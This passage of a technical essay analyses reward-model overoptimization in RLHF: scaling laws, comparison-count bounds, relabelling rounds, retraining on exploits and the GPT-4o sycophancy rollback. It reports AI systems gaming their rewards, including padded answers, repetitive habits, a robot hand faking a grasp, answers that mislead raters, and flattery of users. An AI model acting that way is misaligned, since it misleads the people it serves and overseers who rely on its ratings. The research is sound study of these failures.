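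The gold reward can differ from the truth. For the sponge riddle, the best of 30,000 draws was that a pothole lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55 and the right answer, "A sponge", at 0.48, so the wrong answer counts as an improvement in the experiment.

A newer study has the same difficulty. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes. In one setting, the policy with the highest gold rating began 94% of its stories with the same line. Across two settings, the gold model rated policies trained with one kind of judge well above those trained with another, but when a different model compared 80 pairs of their stories, it preferred the one from the higher-rated policy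 only 42 times.

Experimenters accept these problems because people can't supply scores quickly enough to follow a training run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic gold rewards for this reason. Its own more realistic test used GPT-4o in place of people.

Using human labels doesn't solve the problem if the same labels are used for both training and testing. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic split their human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They optimized policies against reward models from the first half and scored the results with reward models from the second. The two scores agreed early in training and then diverged, and larger reward models were more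 robust to this optimization.

The effect of size also appears with real human labels and with reward models of up to 52 billion parameters. But the researchers caution that the two halves may share the same failures. The design can't detect shared failures, just as held-out readings can't reveal a shared offset.

Experiments with an independent measure of the truth show that the error this result leaves out can be large. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF raised people's approval rate for a model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were correct.

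### Does the problem disappear with scale?

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it is nearly true by design that overoptimization disappears as reward models grow. Outside that experiment, it would disappear only if label error were harmless or also shrank as the models grew.

A small extension of the best-of-n law, which does not come from the paper, illustrates what could happen if the labels contain errors. Suppose the gold reward is still d(α − βd), but exploiting label error lowers the true reward by a further γd², to d(α − (β + γ)d). A larger reward model reduces β but leaves γ unchanged. The table uses α = 1 and γ = 0.1.

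| β | Best divergence for gold reward (nats) | Best divergence for true reward (nats) | True reward if gold reward sets the budget | Highest possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 0.16 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 6.3 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0 | Unlimited | 25 | Falls without limit | 2.50 |

As the reward model improves, the best divergence rises for both the gold reward and the true reward, so it is right to relax restraint somewhat. But the best divergence for the true reward never exceeds 25 nats, so some restraint is always needed. An engineer who sets the divergence budget by the gold reward benefits from better reward models only until β falls to 0.20, or twice γ. Further improvements make the final policy worse because the engineer relaxes restraint too far. Once β is below γ, the policy is worse than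 it was before optimization.

The outcome depends on the assumed form of the label error. If the error acted like independent normal noise, for example, no restraint would be needed. The table also extends the law well beyond 10 nats, the limit of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n tests.

Extrapolating the trend to larger reward models has a similar weakness. If β keeps falling linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, it reaches zero at some finite size and then turns negative, and the best-of-n law then predicts ever faster improvement without a peak. The trend must change before then, but we can't tell how from reward models with at most 3 billion parameters.

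Raychev and colleagues tested whether the benefit of size holds for newer reward models, called judges, which are language models that compare two responses in words. Their judges had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters and learned from the gold model's labels. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger verdict-only judges led to better results by the gold model's ratings, even when the judge was much larger than the policy. Among the judges that reasoned, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

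They also found that a better fit to the labels did not guarantee a better policy. The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold labels more often on a fixed test set, but the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a judge that was 79% accurate trained a better policy than a later version of itself that was 82% accurate. These results suggest that held-out accuracy alone does not explain robustness. People wrote the stories in the test set, so accuracy on it is weak evidence of how a judge handles the stories that a policy produces during optimization.

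The evidence on larger policies is also mixed. With a reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while the smaller ones peaked near the end of training. This contrasts with Gao and colleagues' result, although training steps and divergence are different measures. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to Gao and colleagues' result. Its policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all trained against the same weak grader, and the share of newly credited points that a panel of stronger models rejected grew at a similar rate at every size.

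A larger policy does not make up for a bad reward either. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a poorly designed reward gave worse answers than its starting model in 55% of comparisons. Improving the reward helped far more than using a larger model, though some reward hacking remained at that size.

Gao and colleagues also did not expect their laws to cover deliberate manipulation of a reward model. The models they studied were too weak to do this, and they warned that the laws may break down for models that can.

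## How far can a policy be optimized with a given number of comparisons?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduce overoptimization, but they found no clean rule for how much further a policy can then be optimized. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the best divergence budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each extra nat of divergence takes about 2.7 times as much data. Their experiment supports a related law about how much reward a policy can gain, but it doesn't test the rule for the budget.

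### Choosing from a list of compared responses

The model starts with a long list of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, regardless of its reward. Annotators compare M pairs of responses without knowing which prompt will come next. The policy then uses the comparisons to pick one of the relevant responses. Its gain is the average gold reward of its picks minus μ. The starting policy picks without any information about rewards, so its gain is zero.

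For example, suppose p is 0.01 and annotators compare 100,000 pairs, with no response in more than one pair. The comparisons then cover 200,000 responses, about 2,000 of which are relevant to any one prompt.

Aouad and colleagues prove that if a policy's average divergence from the starting policy is at most K nats, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Within the model, this limit holds no matter how the policy uses the comparisons, so a better way of training the reward model can't get around it.

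### Where the two limits come from

The proof handles K and M separately. For K, take any positive number t. By a standard inequality, the new policy's average of t × (reward − μ) is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of e^(t × (reward − μ)). The starting policy ignores rewards, so the rewards of its picks are normal and that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

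gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Intuitively, a policy can raise its average reward only by favouring responses that the starting policy rarely picks. Under a normal distribution, high rewards become rare so quickly that the gain grows only with the square root of the divergence.

The second limit, which depends on M, comes mostly from counting. The M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so picking one of those has an expected gain of zero. Even with the exact reward of every compared response, the policy could do no better than pick the best relevant one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the limit. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option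 of picking a response that nobody compared.

The two limits are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM), which is roughly log(pM). Increasing the budget K up to this value uses more of the information in the comparisons, and beyond it there is none left to use. The table shows what this rule implies, including the number of best-of-n draws that would use the whole budget.

| Relevant comparisons, pM | Budget, log(pM), in nats | Best-of-n draws | Highest possible gain within the budget |
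|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2,700 | 3.7σ |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 27,000 | 4.3σ |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 270,000 | 4.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2.7 million | 5.3σ |

Doubling the budget from 6.9 to 13.8 nats requires squaring pM, from a thousand to a million. The budget grows slowly in nats, but in draws it grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Huang and colleagues' bound on best-of-n also gives a logarithmic rule, but with a smaller slope. Their best n is proportional to ε^(−2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, so if ε² falls as 1/M, the best n grows as the cube root of M. Ten times as many comparisons then add about 0.8 nats to the best budget, compared with 2.3 nats under Aouad and colleagues' rule. The results differ because Huang and colleagues assume the most harmful reward model with a given error, while Aouad and colleagues ask what the best possible use of the comparisons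 could achieve.

### Can a policy reach the limit?

Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes fairly close. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair once to get a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws e^K of the relevant ranked responses at random and picks the highest. This uses at most K nats and gains about σ√(2K) when K is large. Only about p√(2M) of the ranked responses are relevant, so K can be at most about log(p√(2M)).

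If p stays fixed while M grows, the gain from this construction eventually comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The gap can be larger with a small p and a realistic M. For example, when p = 0.01 and M is a million, the upper limit allows 9.9 nats, but the construction can use only about 2.6.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows that part of this gap comes from the choice of pairs. With the complete ranking, about 14 ranked responses are relevant to a prompt, and the best of them gains about 1.7σ. Suppose annotators instead used the million comparisons to test 10,000 candidates against 100 opponents each, with different opponents for every candidate. About 100 candidates would then be relevant to the prompt, and picking the one with the most wins would gain about 2.3σ. This is still well below the upper limit of 4.5σ, so the best budget for a given dataset remains uncertain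 even within the model.

Noisy labels don't change the form of the law. Aouad and colleagues assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and they score each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. With enough comparisons, the noise averages out. But the guarantee is very weak for datasets of realistic size. If the scale of the noise equals σ, the constant in the proof is below 0.01, so the guaranteed gain is under 1% of the upper limit. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the law describes real reward models with noisy labels.

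### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot dataset, they sampled 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model and grouped them into 300 pairs. They labelled all 300,000 pairs with the gold model, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

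To test each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, or 8.0 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They then fitted a curve of the form a + b·f(M) to the peak rewards from ten dataset sizes, trying four functions for f. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the fits explained the following shares of the variation:

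| Function of M | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results were similar with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by e^(score/τ) to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. They were also similar when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The fits were somewhat looser, but the peak reward still rose with M in much the same way.

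The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it distinguishes much less clearly between √log M and log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a statistical test could not separate the two with either kind of label or either optimization method, and log M fitted the noisy results slightly better. The test also could not separate them for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels and exponential tilting. With noiseless labels, it favoured √log M for both larger proxies.

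Growth in log M, where M is the number of comparisons, is hard to distinguish from growth in √log M, mostly because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000. Over that range, √log M is almost a straight line in log M, departing from one by at most about 4% of its total rise. All four candidate functions grow without limit, so Aouad and colleagues did not test a curve that levels off, which capacity error could eventually produce.

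Larger datasets also covered more prompts and gave the proxy more training steps. Each dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each proxy trained on its data once, in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allowed one training step and the largest allowed 500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training. Gao and colleagues found that extra passes over the same comparisons didn't help, which makes longer training a less likely explanation, but their setup was different.

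### Does the best budget follow the rule?

Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs. Their appendices show full reward curves for four dataset sizes, with and without label noise, but don't relate the peak's position to M. The rule for K is therefore supported only by the theory.

More comparisons can raise the peak gold reward without increasing the best n. Suppose the proxy and the gold reward are jointly normal, so that more draws always help. The best of 8,192 draws by proxy score then has an average gold reward, in standard deviations, of 3.8 times the correlation between the two. If more comparisons raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8, the peak rises from 1.9 to 3.0, but the best n in the experiment is 8,192 in both cases.

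The range of n may also have been too small to test the rule. If p were 1, the best budget would exceed 8.0 nats with just over 3,000 comparisons. It would stay within the tested range for every dataset only if p were about 0.01 or less. Nobody has measured p, and it can't be estimated from the fitted curves because they replace it with a free intercept. Without p, the rule can be used to calculate how much to increase a budget when data grow, but not what the budget should be.

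Knowing whether the gain grows as √log M or log M would not settle this either. The square root comes from assuming that gold rewards are normally distributed. If the probability of high rewards fell only exponentially, the gain would grow roughly as log M, but the best budget would still be about log(pM), because that part of the argument depends only on how many responses are relevant. Aouad and colleagues found that gold rewards had a longer tail on the low side than on the high side for all four test prompts they checked.

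A direct test would record the best n for each dataset size. Over a 500-fold increase in comparisons, Aouad and colleagues' rule predicts that the best budget grows by 6.2 nats, while the cube-root rule predicts 2.1. But best-of-n requires a lot of computation at large budgets. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, drawing and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours and reached only 8.4 nats. At the same rate, reaching 13.8 nats would take about 150,000 GPU-hours.

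### Other experiments that varied the amount of data

Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons. They used one set of datasets with noiseless labels and another with 25% of the labels reversed at random. They trained each proxy four times with different random seeds, applied best-of-n to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, and scored the results with the gold model that had supplied the labels.

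Khalaf and colleagues found more overoptimization with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. This is consistent with the idea that better data call for less restraint, but they did not fit a law to the position or height of the peak.

Some of their runs don't fit the idea at all, because the gold reward fell as soon as n rose above 1. Khalaf and colleagues tentatively suggest that with a large dataset the proxy's errors may appear early. But the second draw can lower the average gold reward only if the proxy's ranking is negatively correlated with the gold reward, and more comparisons labelled by the gold model should make that less likely. A failed training run could also explain the drop. In some runs with noisy labels, the gold reward stayed flat or fell at first and then rose at large n, so a budget based on the early part of the curve would have been too small.

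The study of ensembles also varied the amount of data, using 44-million-parameter proxies and 25% label noise. More comparisons led to a higher gold reward for the same amount of optimization, but the study did not report how the peak moved as the data increased.

The best amount of restraint depends on more than the number of comparisons. One study trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then used the lowest of the five scores for each response. With this proxy, best-of-n showed no overoptimization up to 8.4 nats, even with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning with noisy labels, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also reduced the final reward considerably.

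### Why too large a budget does no harm in the model

In Aouad and colleagues' theorem, any budget beyond log(pM) is wasted but doesn't risk overoptimization, although they warn that it does. The proxy they construct is a posterior mean, so optimizing it needs no restraint, but ordinary reward models don't have this protection.

The model also leaves out one danger of moving away from the starting policy. In the model, a response that nobody has compared has an expected reward of μ, the same as the starting policy's average. But a real language model's usual responses are much better than arbitrary text, so moving towards unfamiliar text can lower the policy's expected reward.

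*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a related model that includes this danger. In this model, a very capable AI system optimizes a proxy over a huge set of outcomes, only some of which it can bring about. An untrained policy does little and preserves a tolerable situation, while most of the outcomes the system could bring about are far worse. Under these conditions, full optimization is safe only if the proxy carries at least D/a bits of information about the true reward. Here a is the highest chance that the system can bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures how far the required level of safety is above the value of a typical outcome.

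For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the required average is 0.5, and the corresponding figure for typical outcomes is 0.01, then D is 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, and so at least 2.3 million comparisons, because each provides at most one bit. The small a has the same effect as a small p in Aouad and colleagues' model, since most of the information concerns outcomes that turn out to be unavailable.

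With less information, some restraint is necessary, but the proxy can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy that, when optimized by a limited amount, produces a better policy than the untrained one, as long as the untrained policies are not all equally good. They don't show how the safe amount of optimization grows with the number of bits.

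Both models assume that knowing one outcome's reward doesn't help predict another's. Real reward models do generalize, and Aouad and colleagues' experiment depends on this because none of the test responses appeared in the training comparisons. Taken literally, their theory predicts no gain on new responses. They describe p as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons generalize across prompts. Marklund and colleagues treat generalization more explicitly by grouping outcomes that share a reward. The same bound then applies to groups, which reduces the information needed if the system is more likely to be able to reach a group than any single outcome in it.

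### How a fixed label error changes the rule

In Aouad and colleagues' model and experiment, the labels are correct apart from random noise, so the best budget can keep growing as comparisons are added. The effect of a systematic label error would depend on the error's shape.

If the error is a normally distributed offset that is independent of the gold reward and has a quarter of its variance, the highest possible gain falls by about 11%, but the best budget is still about log(pM).

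The rule does not hold when the error is concentrated in a few responses. In the earlier example where raters misjudge 1% of responses, the best budget with unlimited comparisons is only 4.3 nats, but the rule already gives 9.2 nats for 10,000 relevant comparisons. Adding noise from limited data raised the best budget in that example to 9.6 nats, so more data can lower the best budget even though the rule raises it.

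Under Huang and colleagues' bound, a permanent error limits the best n. In the earlier illustration, the limit was about 21.5 draws, or 2.1 nats, and raising it by one nat would require dividing the permanent error by about 4.5.

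## Which errors do more data and larger models remove?

When a policy exploits its reward model, engineers often collect more data or train a larger model. Whether this helps depends on which error the policy is exploiting. The source of the new data also matters, because comparing pairs of the starting policy's responses reduces different errors than comparing pairs of the optimized policy's responses. The table matches four remedies to the errors they mainly reduce.

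| Remedy | Error that it mainly reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More comparisons of the same kind | Estimation error | Capacity error, label error, and errors on responses that the starting policy rarely gives |
| A larger reward model | Capacity error | Label error and errors from poor coverage |
| Comparisons between the optimized policy's responses | Errors from poor coverage | Label error |
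| Better labels or a better reward design | Label error | Estimation error, if the new labels are scarce |

Suppose, for example, that a policy writes needlessly long answers because its reward model overrates them. This could have happened for any of four reasons:

- The dataset was small, and longer answers happened to win most of its comparisons.
- The reward model is too small to tell a thorough answer from a padded one.
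- The starting policy never wrote more than 500 words, so no comparison showed that 2,000 words is too many.
- The raters like long answers, even padded ones.

The policy behaves the same way in all four cases, but more comparisons of the same kind would fix only the first.

### More comparisons and larger reward models

More comparisons of the same kind keep helping, but with diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues fitted a √log M curve to peak gold reward, where M is the number of comparisons. The curve also explained 97% to 99% of the variation for their two larger proxies. On such a curve, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons helps as much as going from 10,000 to about 140,000. The same gold model supplied the labels and the final scores, so the experiment provides no evidence about label error.

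The best evidence that larger reward models help during optimization comes from the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, which used language models as judges. Each policy's Elo rating was based on the gold model's verdicts on pairs of stories. When the policy had 4 billion parameters and the judges gave only a verdict, the average of a run's five best ratings was 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. On the usual Elo scale, the 163-point difference between the smallest and largest judges corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons.

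Raychev and colleagues also fitted a simple model to 16 combinations of judge size, policy size and judge type. Each doubling of judge size was associated with about 136 more points for verdict-only judges and 116 for judges that reasoned first. These figures come from a small set of runs and may not hold for larger judges.

Training a judge on the gold model's labels also helped. In a separate ranking, the policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge reached a peak rating of 961 when the judge had been trained on about 20,000 labelled pairs, compared with 476 when it had not. For judges that reasoned first, training the judge also raised the policy's peak, to 803, but the benefit was gone by step 460, when that policy had fallen to 501 and the untrained judge's policy was at 542.

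Raychev and colleagues also varied the KL weight, τ. With a verdict-only judge, the peak rating rose from under 400 at τ = 0.1 to over 1,100 at τ = 0.002, the smallest value they tried. This judge needed little restraint from the KL penalty. They didn't repeat the test with judges of other sizes, so their results don't show whether a larger judge needs less.

All of these ratings come from the gold model that labelled the judges' training data. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories. The results therefore show that larger judges imitate the gold model better under optimization. They could not reveal an error in the gold model or a bias among Reddit voters.

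*WorldPM* (2025) covers a wider range of sizes, though its main tests use fixed datasets. It trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from public forums. The models got consistently better at identifying deceptive features of responses with more data and with larger models. On questions of objective knowledge, improvement appeared in the larger models. On the subjective preferences of small groups of people or AI systems, the results showed no trend with scale.

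Label error could explain the missing trend, because a model can learn what forum users like without learning what another group likes. But a small group's preferences are also noisy, which limits how well any model can predict them.

A larger reward model isn't always an option. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* points out that developers generally start from an extensively pretrained language model, so a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained model.

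### Eight reward models on hacked responses

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each test pair contained a sound response and a hacked one with a specific flaw, such as unsupported authority, a missing reasoning step or a missing caveat. The reward models preferred the sound response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. The smallest model scored lowest, but an 8-billion-parameter model scored highest, and the 20-billion-parameter model came third with 79.9%.

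These models differ in training data and design as well as size. The two with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1% and 71.8%, a gap of 12 points. Within the InternLM2 family, the score rose from 70.0% with 1.8 billion parameters to 79.9% with 20 billion. Size probably helps, but other choices can matter as much. Even within that family, the larger model did worse on one kind of unsupported authority, scoring 79% to the smaller model's 96%.

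This test can detect systematic errors that comparison with a gold model would miss. Two attorneys wrote or revised the sound responses to the legal and policy questions, so the right answer didn't depend on the labels used to train the reward models. When the hacked response differed by leaving out appropriate caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the sound response only 21% of the time. Random errors would have produced a rate near 50%, so this model must systematically favour overconfident answers.

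The test can't show whether such a preference came from biased labels, too small a model or a lack of similar examples in training. Liu and colleagues also didn't optimize a policy in this test, so the scores don't show how quickly a policy would find these weaknesses.

### Why a fixed set of comparisons may not be enough

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that a fixed dataset is unlikely to cover the responses an optimized policy gives.

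For a cautious method of learning from a fixed dataset, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

√(C/n),

where n is the number of comparisons. Here C is the largest factor by which a preference model's squared error can grow between the dataset and the comparisons that matter for the best policy. If C doubles, keeping the same guarantee takes twice as many comparisons.

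Ye and colleagues give two reasons to expect a huge C in practice. In RLHF runs at Anthropic, the optimized policy was on average more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times as likely as the starting policy to give a response. Ye and colleagues also measured a KL divergence of 456 nats between two of Google's Gemma chat models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 2 billion, so one model's responses may be a poor guide to the other's.

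These figures make the problem plausible but don't prove it, because they measure probabilities rather than the prediction errors that C measures. Small differences in wording add up over a long response, so two policies can have a very large divergence even when their responses mean much the same thing. A reward model that ignores differences in wording could still score the new responses accurately.

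As an alternative, Ye and colleagues propose collecting new comparisons from the current policies throughout training. The number needed then no longer depends on C, but on how often a preference model that fits all the earlier comparisons can still mispredict preferences between new responses. Both guarantees assume that the model can express the true preferences and that the labels reflect them, so neither covers capacity error or label error.

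In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on three rounds of fresh comparisons beat one trained on a fixed dataset 78% of the time, as judged by the model that had supplied the labels. When GPT-4, which had not supplied the labels, was the judge, the policy trained on fresh data won 17.7% of the time against a reference model, and the one trained on fixed data won 9.4%. But the method with fresh data also compared more responses per prompt, so better coverage may account for only part of the gain.

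### The effect of relabelling in rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their law for reinforcement learning to k rounds. In each round, engineers collect fresh comparisons, train a new reward model and optimize the policy further. Let d be the total distance from the starting policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, so that each round covers d/k. Under the single-round law, one round adds

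(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward. Multiplying by k gives the total,

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

For the same total distance, k rounds therefore add βd·log k to the gold reward. The αd term is the same as with one round, so in this formula, relabelling doesn't reduce the noise-like error that Gao and colleagues associate with α.

To find the best total distance, set the derivative α − β − β log d + β log k to zero, which gives

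d* = k · exp(α/β − 1).

This is k times the best distance for a single round. Because d is the square root of the divergence, the best total divergence is k² times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the best total rises from 7.4 nats with one round to 118 nats with four. But the policy should still move only 7.4 nats in each round before engineers collect new comparisons.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for very large k, because it predicts that the gold reward at a fixed total distance grows without limit as engineers divide that distance into ever smaller rounds. The predicted growth is unlimited because the single-round law has an infinite slope at zero.

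Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of relabelling. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their main proxies had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled 1,000 new comparisons in each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold reward stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergences.

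The results for different training datasets help separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the amount of data. Reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better in the fourth round than in the first. The amount of data was the same, so the improvement must have come from where the comparisons were drawn. Reward models trained on all 4,000 comparisons did better still, as expected if the extra data also reduced estimation error.

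The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Proxies with 160 million parameters did better than those with 70 million.

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting each round from the original policy. When they continued from the latest policy, as Gao and colleagues' formula assumes, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is an imperfect test of the formula because each round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps and could go well past its peak. But it shows that new comparisons may not fix an already overoptimized policy.

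In this experiment, too, the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores. Real raters would bring the same biases to every round. Suppose that label error lowers the true reward by 0.1d² in the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5. Going from one round to four then raises the best distance for the true reward from 1.5 to 3.1, and the best distance for the gold reward from 2.7 to 10.9. An engineer who stopped at the best distance for the gold reward would get a true reward of 0.62 with one round and −6.4 with four. In this invented case, better coverage makes the outcome far worse because it leads the engineer to optimize further against the same biased labels.

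### Retraining a reward model on known exploits

Once engineers know how a policy exploits a reward model, they can add examples of those exploits to the training data. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried this with a 35-billion-parameter language model trained to act as a counsellor. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The researchers estimated the policy's true quality with a separate benchmark of mental health conversations.

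With the original reward model, the proxy score kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. The policy also learned to ask several questions in one message.

Baldo and colleagues used a language model to identify such habits during training, then built about 15,000 new pairs of responses. In each pair, the preferred response had a high score from the original reward model and none of these habits, while the other had at least one. The researchers added these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model.

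The new reward model's mean accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before. When a policy was optimized against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The policy learned mostly different habits this time.

The new pairs covered only the exploits that Baldo and colleagues had already found, so the policy could still find others. The original reward model also helped choose the preferred responses, so it could have passed on some of its mistakes. There was only one round of retraining, and Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that more rounds might have helped. But the test-set accuracy did not show that the new reward model was still easy to exploit.

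Retraining can correct the flaws it targets, but finding every important flaw in advance is much harder. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their eight reward models on a mixture that included examples of hacked responses, every model's scores on the targeted kinds of flaw rose, by 2 to 17 percentage points.

Some of the remaining problem may be label error. A psychologist comparing two replies may reasonably prefer one that begins with "Okay". The habit becomes annoying only when most replies begin that way, and comparisons of single replies can't show this, however many there are. Baldo and colleagues also tried training on longer conversations, with the policy's earlier replies included in the reward model's input. Reward hacking still occurred, with some of the same habits.

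Penalizing new habits as they appeared during training worked better. With this method and the original reward model, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The benchmark is separate from the psychologists' annotations, so it can reveal errors that those annotations share. But language models assign the scores, and a lower score doesn't show whether the labels, the coverage or the reward model's capacity caused it.

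### Better reward design and larger policies

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* scaled the policy instead of the reward model, training models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images or refuse if answering would be unsafe. The rewards came from fixed rules, which have no estimation error, so more data would not improve them.

The first reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for evidence from the image. A separate 235-billion-parameter model classified each response as reward hacking or not. The table shows the percentage it classified as hacking on the clear-cut questions.

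| Policy parameters | Form only | Answer keywords | Answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked less under every reward. But training with the reward based only on form lowered the average quality of responses at every size, by 0.98 points on the judge's scale for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest. Training with the reward that used answer keywords raised average quality at every size. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the keyword reward hacked slightly less than a 32-billion-parameter policy trained with the form-based one.

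Adding information to a reward helps only if the check on that information is reliable. The keyword check for image evidence made hacking more common, because a response could pass it by mentioning objects without using them properly. On a different task, which involved questions about charts, a language model checked the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

This design can expose errors in the reward rules, because the judge is separate from them, but not the judge's own errors. The judge belongs to the same family of models as the policies. The design also doesn't test larger reward models, since the rules were the same for every policy size.

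### Plentiful ratings with a shared bias

People can give misleading labels even when they try to judge honestly. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More ratings of the same video would have reinforced the trick, while a second camera angle might have exposed it. Gao and colleagues point to recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI systems to help them evaluate harder tasks, as a step towards reducing such errors.

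The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is an example from a deployed product. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a shortage of user feedback probably doesn't explain the model's flattery. In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

According to a fuller account from OpenAI, testing missed the problem. The company tried the update on a small number of users and got good results on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. But the update had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings, so a test that relied on them could easily share the reward's bias, just as the held-out readings shared the offset in the shrinkage example.

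OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because users who tried it seemed to like it. The testers acted like a second group of raters with different biases, and their judgement turned out to be more useful than the much larger body of user feedback.

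The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The company believed that its changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

OpenAI planned to test for sycophancy before future launches and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should be a better label if people eventually tire of flattery, but it would not identify bad advice that leaves users satisfied.

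## Does safety that rests on restraint wear away as data and models scale?

Restraint that guards only against estimation error loses its purpose as data accumulate. If people also rely on it for safety, they may lose protection without anyone having decided to remove it. The argument for this worry has three premises:

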